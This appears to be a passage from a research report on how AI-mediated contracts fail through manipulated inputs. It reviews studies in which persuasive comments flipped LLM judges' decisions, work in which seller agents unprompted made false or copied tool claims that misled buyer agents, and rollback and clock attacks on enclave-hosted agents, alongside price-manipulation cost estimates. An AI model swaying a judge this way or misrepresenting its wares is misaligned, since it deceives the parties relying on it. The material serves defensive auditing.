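Specifying the evidence can also make a model's judgments less reliable. In *Evidence Lock Before Commitment*, Singh (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 choose between pairs of answers. In one arrangement, the model first extracted the evidence, then decided from that frozen record alone. Across 24,000 judgments, this lowered agreement with people's preferences by 4 to 6 percentage points compared with extracting the evidence and deciding in a single step. The verdict also depended more often on which answer came first. Singh did not test manipulation, so a frozen record might still be worth using against a dishonest party.

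Some evidence supports using models as judges. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026) gave advanced models controlled access to public information about disputed Polymarket bets and found that their answers closely matched the final outcomes of UMA's votes. A model could therefore do much of the reading of evidence. But UMA's votes can be wrong, as the one on the Ukrainian minerals deal showed, so matching them does not prove that a model is right. The public information was also presumably not written to persuade a model, whereas a party with 500,000 dollars at stake would write to persuade the judge.

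### How far text can sway a model judge

Wang, Chi and Jiang (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Decision*, tested whether outsiders can change a model's decision without giving it any new facts. Their main target was Jev, a commercial model that returns only a probability, a choice or a score. They took 216 questions that Jev answered correctly and let an attacking program attach up to ten short comments, each labelled as coming from outside. The comments could reinterpret the facts but could not add new ones, contradict the record or tell Jev what to answer. A separate model rejected comments that broke these rules.

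The comments reversed 75 of the 216 decisions, or 34.7 percent. In 65 of those cases, an independent check found that the comments contained no new facts or other violations. A successful attack needed about 14 queries to Jev on average. On five other decision models, the same method reversed between 47 and 67 percent of correct decisions.

The most effective comments were arguments about how to interpret the test in the question. In the supplier's case, the issuer might argue that a "distorted" price is one at which holders can't really sell, and that plenty of holders sold at 0.50. The second claim would be true and already in the trading record. If the issuer had the same one-in-three chance with the supplier's judge, trying would be worth more than 170,000 dollars to it and would take a few dozen queries.

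Attacks succeeded most often on questions that called for an overall judgment, such as whether a purchase was meant to distort a price. Jev's answer flipped in about 60 percent of cases that involved a long narrative and 18 percent of yes-or-no reading questions, counting only attacks that passed the independent check. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, similarly reports that judges are much easier to manipulate on tasks such as translation than on mathematics and logic.

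Other studies used cruder methods. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) added persuasive language to flawed solutions without changing their substance. Every judge model tested was vulnerable, and in direct comparisons the persuasive wording could make a worse solution beat a better one. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) tried 15 ways to manipulate judges and 8 defences. The most effective defence, which breaks the text into different units before the model reads it, also made the judge considerably less useful on unmanipulated text. The survey reports success rates of 100 percent for one combined attack, but the models attacked, such as Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B, are small and old by the standards of late 2026.

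How much of this applies to the strongest current models is uncertain. *Evidence Markets* (2026) proposes using a frontier model to judge the evidence people submit, on the principle that a competent judge won't change its mind when the evidence contains no real information. It calls the judge a "centralized point of failure" but expects the problem to shrink as models improve. The decision models that Wang and colleagues tested don't meet that standard. In one family, the share of reversed decisions fell from 62 percent in the smallest model to 48 percent in one five times larger, but was about the same in a third model more than twice the size of the second. Even that third model had only 9 billion parameters, however. Attackers also benefit from better models. On a subset of the questions, using a stronger model to write the comments raised the success rate against Jev from 34 to 58 percent.

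Wang and colleagues also propose a defence that doesn't require a better judge. The application asks the model to decide again without the outside comments and uses that answer. This blocked every attack they replayed, whereas telling Jev to ignore the comments blocked 41 of 75. This defence would suit a dispute over the issuer's purchases, because the model could decide from the blockchain's trading record alone. However, it would discard a comment from the supplier that correctly linked an anonymous buyer to the issuer, unless a reviewer accepted by both parties had first confirmed the link. It would not help the family, because the hotel's description is part of the evidence the model is supposed to read.

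In all these attacks, researchers set out to mislead a model. Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) found in *Toolflation* that agents may mislead a model without being told to. They built two markets from real data tools, one for Amazon and one for Instagram, with ten tools in each. A seller agent wrote each tool's description, knowing only that its objective was to be selected more often. Buyer agents chose a tool from the descriptions alone. The researchers had already run every tool on every question, so they knew which tools could answer it.

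Sellers running on all five tested models added claims over time, including claims about data that their tools usually failed to return. Sellers on four of the models exaggerated mildly, and buyers did as well as before. Those running on Gemini 3.8 Flash went much further and copied the wording of popular competitors until buyers could no longer tell the tools apart. On the Amazon market, the buyers' success rate fell from 89 percent to about 30 percent, roughly what random choice would give.

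A single rewrite usually has much less effect. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), an AI agent improved one product's description, and the product's market share rose by 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points on average, depending on the buyer's model. The change was not statistically significant in three quarters of the combinations of product category and model. The damage in *Toolflation* came from many sellers revising their claims round after round. For the supplier, the risk is that an issuer's agent told only to recover the deposit might write misleading evidence without being asked to.

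### An agent on somebody else's machine

The issuer might offer the supplier an agent instead of a smart contract. The agent would hold the 500,000 dollars, pay it out by the agreed rule, and run in an enclave on the issuer's computer. An attestation would show the supplier that nobody had modified the agent's code, as *AI Identity* (2026) explains. But *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) argues that the supplier should also verify the model, the tools and any other agents that influence the result.

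Even if all of that is in order, the issuer could still control what the agent learns about the world, because an enclave depends on its host computer for services such as the network and storage. *Aurora* (2018) proposed separate protected services for the clock and the network because enclaves of that time couldn't rely on the host for either.

The issuer could manipulate the outcome by changing only the computer's clock. Suppose settlement is at noon, the token has traded at about 0.49 dollars all morning, and at 11:40 it briefly touches 0.50. The issuer sets the clock forward by twenty minutes. The agent concludes that it is noon, fetches a genuine price of 0.50 and returns the deposit. The issuer hasn't bought any tokens, so *c* is close to zero, and the attestation remains valid.

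Fernandez, Brito and Fetzer (2023), in *Triad*, point out that an enclave's protection does not extend to the time the operating system reports, and they propose a group of enclaves that check one another's clocks. According to *TriHaRd* (2025) and *An Open-source Implementation and Security Analysis of Triad's TEE Trusted Time Protocol* (2025), the newer Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, which protect a whole virtual machine, also protect its time counter from a malicious host. But the parties then have to trust a whole operating system, which is harder to audit. The counter also measures only elapsed time, so the agent still needs a reliable source for the starting time.

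Encryption can stop the host from altering a message, but the host can still delay or block it. In the travel contract, the Airlock refunds the 300 euros if nobody has proved completion within 30 days. If the family ran the Airlock, it could hold back the email confirming the visa until the deadline had passed. Ciliberto and colleagues promise only that the contract won't make an unjustified payment, not that a justified one will eventually go through. They write that anyone may host an Airlock because the parties check the code, not who runs it. They also mention using a host that both parties trust, which seems safer when one party would gain from a delay.

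An enclave's saved data is a further weakness. It is usually stored on the host's disk, sealed so that the host can't change it without detection. But the seal on an older file is still valid, so the host could replace the current file with an earlier one. *ElephantAgent* (2026) lists this kind of rollback among the attacks on an agent's memory. If the agency could restore the Airlock to a moment before the hotel received its 5, the recorded rating would disappear and the agent could ask again.

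*ACRFence* (2026) demonstrated related attacks on the feature that lets agents resume from an earlier checkpoint. In one, a crash after a payment caused the agent to restart from before the payment and pay again. In another, a manager approved the deletion of one customer's data, and after the agent deleted it, an employee rewound the agent to just after the approval. The restored state had no record that the permission had been used, so the employee used it again to delete a second customer's data. *ElephantAgent* counters rollback by keeping a separate record of which saved state is the latest and rejecting any state that doesn't match. That record has to be stored where the host can't rewind it.

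A smart contract avoids most of these problems because no single host controls its records. The records of the issuer's original contract were therefore trustworthy, and the contract's only weak input was the price. If the issuer moved the promise into an agent on its own computer, the clock, the network and the stored state would become weak inputs too.

### Linked promises, speed and copies

People could make every promise described so far without AI. Agents might change how many such promises there are, how quickly parties exploit them, and how alike the parties are. The evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence that model judges can be swayed.

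Agents can make and check contracts with little effort, so they may make promises that depend on other promises. Suppose the supplier's agent pledges the expected 500,000 dollars to a lender, and the lender's agent relies on that pledge in a contract with someone else. The last contract checks only whether the previous one has paid. That fact is on the blockchain and nobody can falsify it, but it depends, two contracts back, on the price of a thinly traded token. Anyone who audited only the last contract would miss this and think the input was safe. How often agents will form such chains is conjecture.

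Speed could help either side. Wang and colleagues needed about 14 queries for a successful attack, which suggests that an agent can search for a persuasive input quickly, and AI systems that look for flaws in contract code might also look for cheap ways to move a price. But a supplier's agent could watch the token's pool all day and sell into any suspicious rise within seconds, which would help if the contract used an average price. No agent in the experiments described here moved a market price to escape its own promise.

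Using copies of the same model weakens any safeguard that relies on several independent opinions. If five independent judges are each wrong 10 percent of the time, a majority of them will be wrong less than 1 percent of the time. Five copies of one model that read the same text will tend to make the same mistake, so the panel could be wrong nearly 10 percent of the time. Different models should do better. Of the questions that both Jev and another model, strands-decider, had answered correctly, Wang and colleagues could reverse the answers to 32 on strands-decider only and 2 on Jev only. But they searched for new comments to use against each model, so this doesn't show how often one text would fool both.

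Copies might also act together without communicating. An issuer could run a hundred agents that each buy a few tokens from a separate account, so that no single purchase looks suspicious. A simple script could do this today, and the agents would need no agreement because the issuer controls them all. The harder case is a hundred agents that belong to different issuers, run on the same model, and independently discover that the same price source is easy to move. The nearest evidence comes from the sellers in *Toolflation*, which started each round with no memory of the last and no instruction to cooperate, yet on one model converged on nearly the same text. However, they could read one another's descriptions, and they were competing for customers rather than jointly moving a price.

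## What code audits and detection tools catch

The supplier's agent checked the contract's code before accepting the deal and correctly found no faults in it. How useful such a check is in general depends on how people lose money on blockchains and on whether auditors and their tools notice when an input is easy to manipulate.

### Losses from inputs and losses from code

Beyer (2026), in *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security*, sorted 218 thefts between January 2022 and March 2026 by their main cause. The thefts totalled 7.76 billion dollars. Oracle and price manipulation caused 43 of them and 666 million dollars of the losses, which is a fifth of the incidents but only 8.6 percent of the money. Stolen keys, phishing and other attacks on people and organisations accounted for about half the money. Excluding those losses, the share of price manipulation is 17 percent. A few very large thefts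 dominate the figures (a phishing attack on the exchange Bybit accounts for 18 percent of the total), so one such theft more or fewer could change all of these percentages.

*SoK*, a 2025 review of 50 large attacks on smart contracts (not the 2021 survey with the same short title), attributes 13 of them to price manipulation. Those 13 caused losses of 280 million dollars, out of roughly a billion for all 50. Only 19 of the 50 attacks depended on a code defect alone. The others combined several weaknesses or involved a human mistake.

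None of these counts separates inputs from code cleanly. The attacker who sent false bitcoin prices to Ostium first broke into the company's systems, so the attack might appear under compromised keys in a list of main causes. Code faults are also often counted as input failures. Of the 276 attacks that Wu and colleagues collected, only 93, about a third, came from trusting a bad price source. In 75 of those, the contract took its price straight from a market that the attacker could move. Most of the other 183 came from faulty bookkeeping or from code that let someone corrupt a pool's reserves, as in the XDK attack.

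These studies also count only thefts, so an issuer that recovered its own deposit would probably not appear in any of them.

### The shift in flash-loan losses

*Flash loan attackers are ditching oracle manipulation for protocol logic exploits* (Chowdhary, 2026) describes a peer-reviewed study by Tim Hall and Remo Stieger in the *Journal of Financial Crime*. Hall and Stieger searched 20.6 billion transactions on seven blockchains and found 72 flash-loan attacks between February 2020 and July 2024, with losses of 1.21 billion dollars. They sorted the attacks into 14 types, some of which manipulate a price feed while the rest exploit flaws in a service's logic. Price-feed manipulation accounted for 72 percent of the losses up to January 2022 and 45 percent after that, and logic flaws accounted for the rest.

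The study is weak evidence that oracles are becoming a minor problem. Two attacks in the later period, on the lending service Euler and on Beanstalk, together cost about 378 million dollars, nearly a third of the losses in the whole study. Beanstalk presumably counts as a logic flaw there because nobody tampered with a price feed. But the attacker won with borrowed votes, which are a manipulated input as this report uses the term.

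Counting only flash-loan attacks also leaves out manipulators who used their own money. The attackers of Mango Markets and Nostra, for example, didn't need flash loans. A flash loan can't move an average price by itself, so we would expect manipulators to stop relying on flash loans as more services adopted averages or outside price feeds.

Later attacks exploited both code errors and manipulable prices. In November 2025 the exchange Balancer lost more than 100 million dollars to a rounding error in its code (Chan, Lam and Shipp, *How Flash Loans Amplified a Rounding Error into a $100+ Million Loss*). In September 2026 the Tectonic attacker borrowed a similar sum by inflating a token's price.

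Chowdhary calls bad price data "a fixable oracle problem", which may be true for a lender but not for an issuer that profits from the bad price.

### What auditors report

Beyer also collected 23,818 findings from the public audit reports of 22 security firms. Oracle and price manipulation made up 4.3 percent of them. The share rose from about 2 percent in 2022 to 6 or 7 percent more recently. Beyer warns that the findings and the thefts come from different sets of projects. The gap between 4.3 percent of findings and 8.6 percent of losses therefore doesn't show that auditors miss half of the oracle problems.

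Nearly half of the 218 thefts (105) hit projects that had at least one public audit. An audit normally covers the source code of one version of a program, and nine of the twelve largest thefts from audited projects, including the Beanstalk theft, had causes outside that scope. Beyer doesn't conclude that audits are useless.

An audit of the supplier's contract could have the same limitation. The auditor could correctly report that the program compares the pool's price with $0.50 and transfers the money accordingly, without checking how much money is in the pool or who put it there.

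### Early tools

Automated tools look for flaws much faster than people can. In 2024 Chaliasos and colleagues tested five widely used tools on 127 large attacks and found that they could have prevented only 8 percent. All of the preventable attacks involved reentrancy, a bug that lets an attacker call a contract again before it has updated its records, and none of them involved a manipulated price. However, the five tools were general-purpose, and some researchers had already built tools specifically for price manipulation.

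*ProMutator* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2021) simulates price attacks on a contract without needing its source code. It reruns a past transaction on a local copy of the blockchain, with the trading pools' price data multiplied or divided by a factor between 1.2 and 10. It flags the contract if the false price changes how many tokens the contract pays out or takes in, or if the contract grants a request that it would reject at the real price, such as a request for too large a loan.

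Using only transactions from before the attacks, ProMutator found the weakness behind five of six well-known attacks from 2020, including those on bZx and Harvest Finance. It missed the one behind the Cheese Bank attack because Cheese Bank updated its stored prices in a separate step that ordinary borrowers didn't trigger. In a test of 5,964 contracts, the tool flagged 219 possible flaws. The team checked 50 of these by hand and confirmed 27. Most of the 23 false alarms came from contracts that traded in the same pool they read the price from, which could make an attack unprofitable.

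ProMutator would flag the supplier's contract if given a trial settlement to replay, because raising the price from 0.40 to 0.50 dollars changes who gets the money. But it would flag the contract whether the pool held a million dollars or a billion, since it changes the price directly without calculating what a manipulator would have to spend to move it. It also skips average prices, on the assumption that they are expensive to manipulate. A contract that used a half-hour average would therefore pass, even though at a true price of 0.49 dollars the issuer could escape for about 15,000 dollars.

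OVer, a framework Deng and colleagues presented in 2024, calculates which limits in a contract's rules would keep it safe even if the oracle's price is wrong. This suits a lending service, which can demand extra collateral to allow for an error of, say, 10 percent. The supplier's contract has no such margin, so if the true price is just under 0.50 dollars, a tiny error can send the whole deposit to the wrong party.

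### Seven detectors and 276 attacks

Wu and colleagues compared seven more recent detectors in November 2026. They ran five on their set of 276 attacks and took the results for the other two, DeFort and DeFiScope, from earlier papers, which used a smaller set of 95. They measured false alarms on 441 well-regarded applications.

| Detector | What it examines | Attacks found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
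| DeFiRanger | Past transactions | 69 of 276 | 0 |
| DeFort | Past transactions | 50 of 95 | 0 |
| DeFiScope | Past transactions, with a language model | 76 of 95 | 0 |
| DeFiTainter | Compiled code | 96 of 276 | 7 |
| SmartCat | Compiled code, mainly the attacker's | 139 of 276 | Not tested |
| GPTScan | Source code, with GPT-4o | 134 of 276 | 54 |
| PMDetector | Source code, with GPT-4.1 | 87 of 276 | 13 |

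SmartCat has the best result on the full set, at 50.4 percent, but it works mainly by recognising the program an attacker writes to carry out the attack. An issuer that buys tokens through an ordinary trading account doesn't need such a program. The detectors that examine transactions raised no false alarms, but they can't work until a transaction has been submitted. They might catch an attack while the transaction is pending, unless the attacker sends it privately. Such a detector could also help a supplier prove afterwards what the issuer did.

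DeFiTainter, GPTScan and PMDetector can examine a contract before anyone attacks it. DeFiTainter and PMDetector trace whether a value that outsiders can influence reaches a sensitive operation, such as a payment. GPTScan picks out suspicious functions by their names and keywords, then uses a language model to assess them. GPTScan and PMDetector couldn't analyse 36 of the attacks, because nobody had published the source code.

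The supplier's problem most resembles the attacks in which a contract took its price directly from a market. These attacks are the simplest kind, but the detectors still missed many of them. Of the attacks each tool could analyse, SmartCat found 36 of 69, DeFiTainter 29 of 75, and DeFiRanger 16 of 72.

Some of the misses had little to do with how well the language model could reason. In an attack on a project called WSM, a function named "fetchPrice" set a token's price directly from an exchange's quote. The name didn't match any of GPTScan's rules for price manipulation, so GPTScan never showed the function to the model. Wu and colleagues suggest involving the model earlier, so that it can look for weaknesses that no rule covers.

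Seven of PMDetector's 13 false alarms rested on unsupported assumptions about outside dependencies. The tool could detect that a price affected a payment, but it didn't always establish whether an attacker could realistically control that price. To settle this for the issuer's token, someone would have to examine the market as well as the code.

Detection tools can look better in their developers' own tests. *A Lifecycle-Oriented Detection and Defense Framework for Price Manipulation Attacks in DeFi* presents a tool that searches contract code for four patterns, including unchecked price data and unsafe ways of reading a pool's price. The paper reports that the tool was 94.38 percent accurate and found 92.31 percent of the flaws in a test set its developers built. Wu and colleagues did not test this tool, but they examined the attacks that the makers of six other detectors had used to evaluate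 them. In five of the six collections, at least 60 percent of the cases belonged to two of the eleven types of weakness.

### AI agents as auditors

An AI agent can read a whole project and write its own tests, so it isn't limited to fixed patterns. In December 2025, Anthropic reported testing ten models on 405 contracts that attackers had exploited. Together, the models produced working attacks on 207 of them.

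OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) followed in February with a benchmark that tests how well AI agents find, repair and exploit roughly 120 flaws from 40 past audits. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 found the most flaws, 45.6 percent, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities*. GPT-5.3-Codex did best at the other two tasks, repairing 41.5 percent and exploiting 72 percent of the flaws it was tested on. GPT-5, released about six months earlier, exploited 31.9 percent, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI and Paradigm launch EVMbench smart contract benchmark*.

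OpenZeppelin (2026) found that the benchmark behind these scores labelled at least four flaws as high severity that nobody could exploit in practice. The models may also have seen many of the audit reports during training. Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, therefore tested agents on 22 real attacks that took place after the models' release. The best agent identified the flaw in 13 of the 20 cases that the researchers could grade. But when five agents each had six hours to carry out each attack on a copy of the blockchain, every attempt failed.

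That last result is probably out of date. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* finds that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026, was a big jump in AI's ability to exploit weaknesses in code. The detection scores also come from models that have since been replaced.

In one case study, Peng and colleagues tested AI agents on Abracadabra, a lending project in which an audit had found four serious flaws. Two involved manipulating an oracle, one of them through an average price. Only 4 of 26 agent set-ups found any of the four. Agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 identified an oracle flaw. This single case doesn't show that agents are generally worse at finding oracle flaws than other flaws.

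The benchmark's detection scores also count only the known flaws an agent finds and don't penalise false alarms. An agent could score well by warning about every price in every contract, but those warnings wouldn't help the supplier decide whether to sign.

A more basic limitation for the supplier is that an agent in the detection test gets a project's code but no internet access. It can learn from the code that the contract reads a pool's price, but not how deep the pool is today or how many tokens the issuer owns. A supplier could give its own agent that information, and extra context can make a large difference. In one EVMbench experiment, hints raised an agent's exploitation score from 65.2 to 95.7 percent. However, those hints were about flaws in the code, and nobody has shown a comparable gain for estimating the cost of moving a price.

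### If proofs about code become cheap

Testing can miss flaws that a mathematical proof would rule out. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Work like this used to take experts years. If smart contracts are verified the same way, their code should have fewer flaws, and a larger share of the remaining risk should lie in their inputs and specifications, which state what the code is meant to do.

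The argument is right about the direction, but Beyer's figures suggest that the effect on total losses would be small. Beyer attributes thefts of 842 million dollars to logic errors, arithmetic errors or reentrancy. If proofs had prevented all of them, price manipulation's share of losses would have risen only from 8.6 to 9.6 percent, because stolen keys and phishing would still account for most of the money. If attacks on people and organisations are left out, the share would have risen from 17 to 22 percent, or to 32 percent if proofs had also prevented every failure of access control (the rules about who may do what).

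Even if manipulated inputs account for a larger share of losses, the total lost through them would grow only if something else changed, for instance if people put more money into contracts because somebody had proved the code correct. That seems plausible, but it is too early for loss figures to show it.

Proofs can also remove some of the risk in inputs, because code handles an input on its way to the contract. At Bonzo Lend, a bug made the verifier accept an invalid signature, and a proof could cover the rule "reject every price without a valid signature". Ostium's false prices carried a signature that its contract recognised, so the same proof would not have stopped them.

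Writing specifications is harder. Some of the 123 libraries' properties, such as never crashing because of a memory error, are desirable in almost any program, so they can be specified without knowing what the program is for. A financial contract needs more specific properties. A proof could have caught Balancer's rounding error if the specification had required that rounding never favour the trader. A proof that Harvest Finance's vault issued shares in proportion to the value of its assets, as measured by the Curve pool, would not have prevented the attack.

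For the supplier, cheaper proofs mainly make it cheaper to confirm what its agent already knew, that the code was correct.

A proof could guarantee more for a contract designed to limit the damage from a wrong price. The alternative contract pays the supplier 10,000 dollars for every cent by which the token falls short of 0.50 dollars. One could prove that a one-cent error in the price never changes the payment by more than 10,000 dollars, regardless of who caused it or how. No such proof is possible for the original all-or-nothing contract.

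## How a counterparty can audit the inputs

The supplier's agent learned from the code that the program compares a price with 0.50 dollars. To find out what the promise is worth, the agent also needs an input audit, which examines where the program's inputs come from, who can influence them and how much that would cost. Futures exchanges already do something similar. Many futures contracts settle in cash at a published price, and the CFTC's *Economic Requirements Interpretative Statement* says the exchange should show that this price reflects the underlying market, resists manipulation and comes from a reliable, public and timely series.

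No standard procedure exists for a private deal between two agents, but the attacks described so far suggest one:

1. List every input, including the time, the right to upgrade the code and the power to change the price source.
2. Trace each input to its origin.
3. Name everyone who can write it, choose it, delay it, bribe the people who report it, or cause the event it records.
4. Estimate the cost of manipulation for as long as the contract requires, in a bad market as well as today.
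5. Add up the gain across all contracts that use the input.
6. Replay the contract with altered inputs.
7. Accept, repair or refuse the contract, and keep watching after signing.

### Finding the inputs and the people behind them

The issuer's contract appears to have one input, but a careful reading finds six:

| Input | Origin | Who could move it |
|---|---|---|
| The token's price | Reserves of the million-dollar pool | Anyone who trades there or funds the pool |
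| The moment of settlement | The first transaction that triggers it after the due date | Whoever sends that transaction |
| The choice of price source | An address stored in the contract | Whoever holds the administrator's key |
| The contract's code | An upgrade function | Whoever holds the same key |
| The token's own rules | The token's program | The issuer, if it can create, merge or freeze tokens |
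| The "dollar" | A token pegged to the dollar | The company behind it |

The token's own rules are easy to overlook. An issuer that can merge every two tokens into one could double the price without buying any. If the issuer can freeze other people's tokens, it can stop arbitrageurs from selling when the price is too high.

*Two thousand years of the oracle problem* (2025), which compares blockchain oracles with the one at Delphi, offers a checklist for tracing an input. The data should come from a known source that stands to lose something if the data is wrong, and the contract should be able to verify that the data is authentic, unaltered and available when needed. The pool's price meets most of these conditions because anyone can read the reserves on the blockchain, but no trader in the pool has promised that the price will be right. The paper also warns about reporters that copy one another's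 answers, which would matter if the price came from a reporting service.

When the supplier lists who can move an input, "the issuer" must include its treasurer, its market maker, any fund it controls and its other agents. The audit might find, for example, that the issuer holds the administrator's key, and that the issuer and an affiliated fund together supplied $400,000 of the pool's $1 million.

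The contract could fix the price source permanently at signing. *Write-Domain Separation and Non-Custodial Enforcement* (2026) points out that this prevents substitution but doesn't help if the original source is compromised. Fixing the source also stops the supplier from replacing it if it gets worse. Zbandut and Goldstein (2026), in *Vault as a credit instrument*, therefore argue that anyone relying on a fixed oracle has to judge whether it will stay good enough for the whole term.

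### Estimating the cost in a bad market

Under the contract as written, the issuer can escape its commitment for about 700 dollars in trading fees by buying, settling and selling back in one transaction. Suppose the issuer offers to use a half-hour average price instead. If the pool holds a million dollars and arbitrageurs correct the price in every block, holding the price at 0.50 dollars would cost 1.87 million dollars, nearly four times the 500,000 at stake.

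The supplier needs this guarantee most when the token's price is falling, and the market may be much thinner then. Zbandut and Goldstein, who study the risks to depositors in blockchain lending services, recommend using a low estimate of the manipulator's cost and treating manipulation as feasible whenever the benefit exceeds that estimate. They also describe a standard cautious assumption that a pool's depth shrinks in proportion to the rise in price volatility.

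Suppose the issuer and its fund withdraw their 400,000 dollars, volatility doubles and half of the other 600,000 leaves, so the pool has 300,000 dollars. If arbitrageurs correct the price only every five minutes, the issuer has to push it up six times in half an hour. By the formula for a single pool, each push from 0.40 to 0.50 costs about 1.25 percent of the pool's dollars, or about 22,000 dollars in total for all six. The example shows why, as Müller and colleagues say, the cost over the required time should be far greater than the gain.

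A second check doesn't require guessing how fast arbitrageurs react. When the issuer lifts the price from 0.40 to 0.50, it overpays by an average of 4.7 cents per token, so it would have to buy about 10.6 million tokens this way to lose 500,000 dollars. If holders unconnected with the issuer have far fewer tokens than that to sell, lengthening the averaging window cannot make holding the price at 0.50 cost as much as the debt.

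The supplier also needs to add up what the issuer could gain across all the contracts that read this pool. Suppose the supplier's agent searches the blockchain and finds that the issuer has promised 300,000 dollars to a second supplier under a contract that reads the same pool and settles the same afternoon. One manipulation would then save the issuer 800,000 dollars across the two contracts. The supplier should do the same calculation for a fall in the price, since the issuer will want to know what the supplier could gain by pushing the price down. *Write-Domain Separation and Non-Custodial Enforcement* treats raising and lowering the price as separate objectives and advises choosing a source and an averaging window that make both unprofitable.

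### Replaying the contract

The supplier's agent can run the contract on a local copy of the blockchain and alter one input at a time. The testing tool ProMutator already does this for prices. The other inputs need the same treatment:

| Altered input | What the original contract does |
|---|---|
| Price of 0.499 dollars, then 0.500 | Pays the supplier 500,000 dollars, then nothing |
| Price of 5,000 dollars | Returns the money to the issuer |
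| Settlement triggered three weeks late | Uses the price at that later moment |
| Empty pool, so no price | Returns the money to the issuer |
| New source that always reports one dollar | Accepts it and returns the money |

Each of these results follows the code as written, but the supplier would object to all except perhaps the first. *A Lifecycle-Oriented Detection and Defense Framework for Price Manipulation Attacks in DeFi* lists missing checks that a test like this can expose, such as a limit on how far a price may jump, a second source for comparison and a check on the price's age.

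Some bad outcomes come from combinations that nobody thought to test. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that AI agents could help draft contracts and search for outcomes that satisfy every clause but that neither party wanted. Their example is a trip whose flight and hotel are each acceptable but have different dates. For the supplier, such a search might find the case where two tokens merge into one.

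### Deciding, and watching afterwards

Given these findings, the supplier should not sign the contract as it stands, because an issuer can spend about 700 dollars to save 800,000. The supplier can ask for fixes or decline the contract.

If the counterparty signs a repaired version of the commitment, its audit will gradually go out of date. For this reason, a federal rule reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Additional requirements for cash-settled contracts* requires US futures exchanges to keep monitoring both the index that settles a contract and the method for determining it. An exchange must also make a good-faith effort to resolve any threat of manipulation, if necessary by amending the contract. Zbandut and Goldstein advise reviewing the pools used to estimate depth at least monthly, because money moves between pools.

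The supplier also needs a way to act on what it sees. Blockchain services often delay changes by 24 to 72 hours so that users can spot a malicious one, but Zbandut and Goldstein note that a crisis may unfold within hours. They suggest pairing a long delay with emergency powers that can only make the rules stricter. In the supplier's contract, a suitable emergency power would let either party postpone settlement but never release the money. Each party should be able to use it only a fixed number of times, because otherwise the issuer could postpone forever.

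### Repairs and what they cost

The simplest fix is to average the price over a longer period. With a full-day average, the issuer would have to push the price back up 288 times instead of six if arbitrageurs corrected it every five minutes. But a longer average is slower to reflect a late crash, so the supplier loses some protection against one.

Independent sources help only if manipulation affects them differently. Song and colleagues, who studied the landowner drying soil before a measurement, prove this for a model in which source *i* reports

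$$Y_i = \theta + \alpha_i s + \varepsilon_i$$

Here *θ* is the true value, *s* is the amount of manipulation, *α<sub>i</sub>* measures how strongly source *i* responds to manipulation, and *ε<sub>i</sub>* is random error. If every source responds equally, the reports look the same as they would if the true value were higher. A rule that relies on the reports alone can then deter manipulation only if it sometimes pays an honest party less when the true value is higher.

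A counterparty can detect manipulation by comparing sources that respond to it differently. Suppose the pool shows a price of 0.50 dollars, while a record of private sales, which responds only a fifth as strongly to the issuer's purchases, shows 0.42. Ignoring random error, these prices fit only if the true price is 0.40 and the purchases raised the pool price by 0.10. Comparing five exchanges linked by arbitrage would not expose the manipulation, because their prices would all rise together.

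Song and colleagues tested the method with eight soil models and simulated manipulation. Ordinary ways of combining the reports overstated the carbon by up to 57 percent, while the method stayed within about 1 percent on average. But when nobody cheated, the method's typical error was 57 percent, compared with 24 percent for a simple weighted average. The supplier would probably also struggle to find a source that is both reliable and slow to follow the pool.

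Capping the sum at stake works poorly for an all-or-nothing contract. In the bad market above, with a half-hour average, lifting the price from 0.49 to 0.50 dollars would cost the issuer less than 200 dollars, so no useful promise would be safe near the threshold. A payment that rises gradually avoids this problem, but the supplier receives less when the price is slightly below 0.50.

A delay before the money moves gives people time to object, but neither side can use the money in the meantime, and somebody has to judge the objection. The contract should also keep the money locked and measure again later if no price arrives or if the price jumps by more than a set limit. After a final deadline, an arbitrator decides, so the money doesn't stay locked for good.

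The parties can also agree not to trade the token on the settlement day, which gives each of them a written promise to show a court. The ban may require the issuer to cancel a planned buyback or suspend its market maker, which could leave the pool thinner that day. The supplier cannot sell into a suspicious rise, so it has to rely on other traders to correct the price.

### Bonds and their triggers

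A bond is money that the issuer loses if someone shows that the issuer manipulated the price. Hernando-Veciana lists limited legal enforceability as one reason manipulation of blockchain prices is hard to deter, and a bond provides a penalty that can be collected without going to court.

A bond meant only to compensate the supplier has to cover the supplier's loss. To deter the issuer it has to be larger, because the issuer might not be caught. Song and colleagues put the minimum at

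$$M = \frac{G}{P - a}$$

where *G* is the gain from cheating, *P* is the chance of catching a cheat and *a* is the chance of wrongly condemning an honest party. Subtracting *a* matters because an issuer that would often lose its bond anyway has less reason to stay honest. In their soil example, inflating the carbon by a fifth gains the landowner 483 dollars, but the test catches this only 7.7 percent of the time and has a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. The bond has to be 17,785 dollars, about four times what an honest landowner earns from the site. If the landowner doubles the reading, the test catches it 29.4 percent of the time, and a bond of 4.1 times the gain is enough.

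Suppose an arbitrator would catch a manipulating issuer 30 percent of the time and wrongly condemn an honest one 5 percent of the time. Under the original contract, the issuer gains roughly 500,000 dollars from manipulation and would need to post a bond of 2 million dollars. An honest issuer would then expect to lose 100,000 dollars to the arbitrator's mistakes. Repairing the price input before setting the bond reduces the gain from manipulation, so the bond can be smaller.

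The supplier should not receive the whole bond. If it did, it could buy tokens through an account that looked like the issuer's and then complain. The contract can limit the supplier's share to its actual loss and send the rest to someone with no stake in the outcome.

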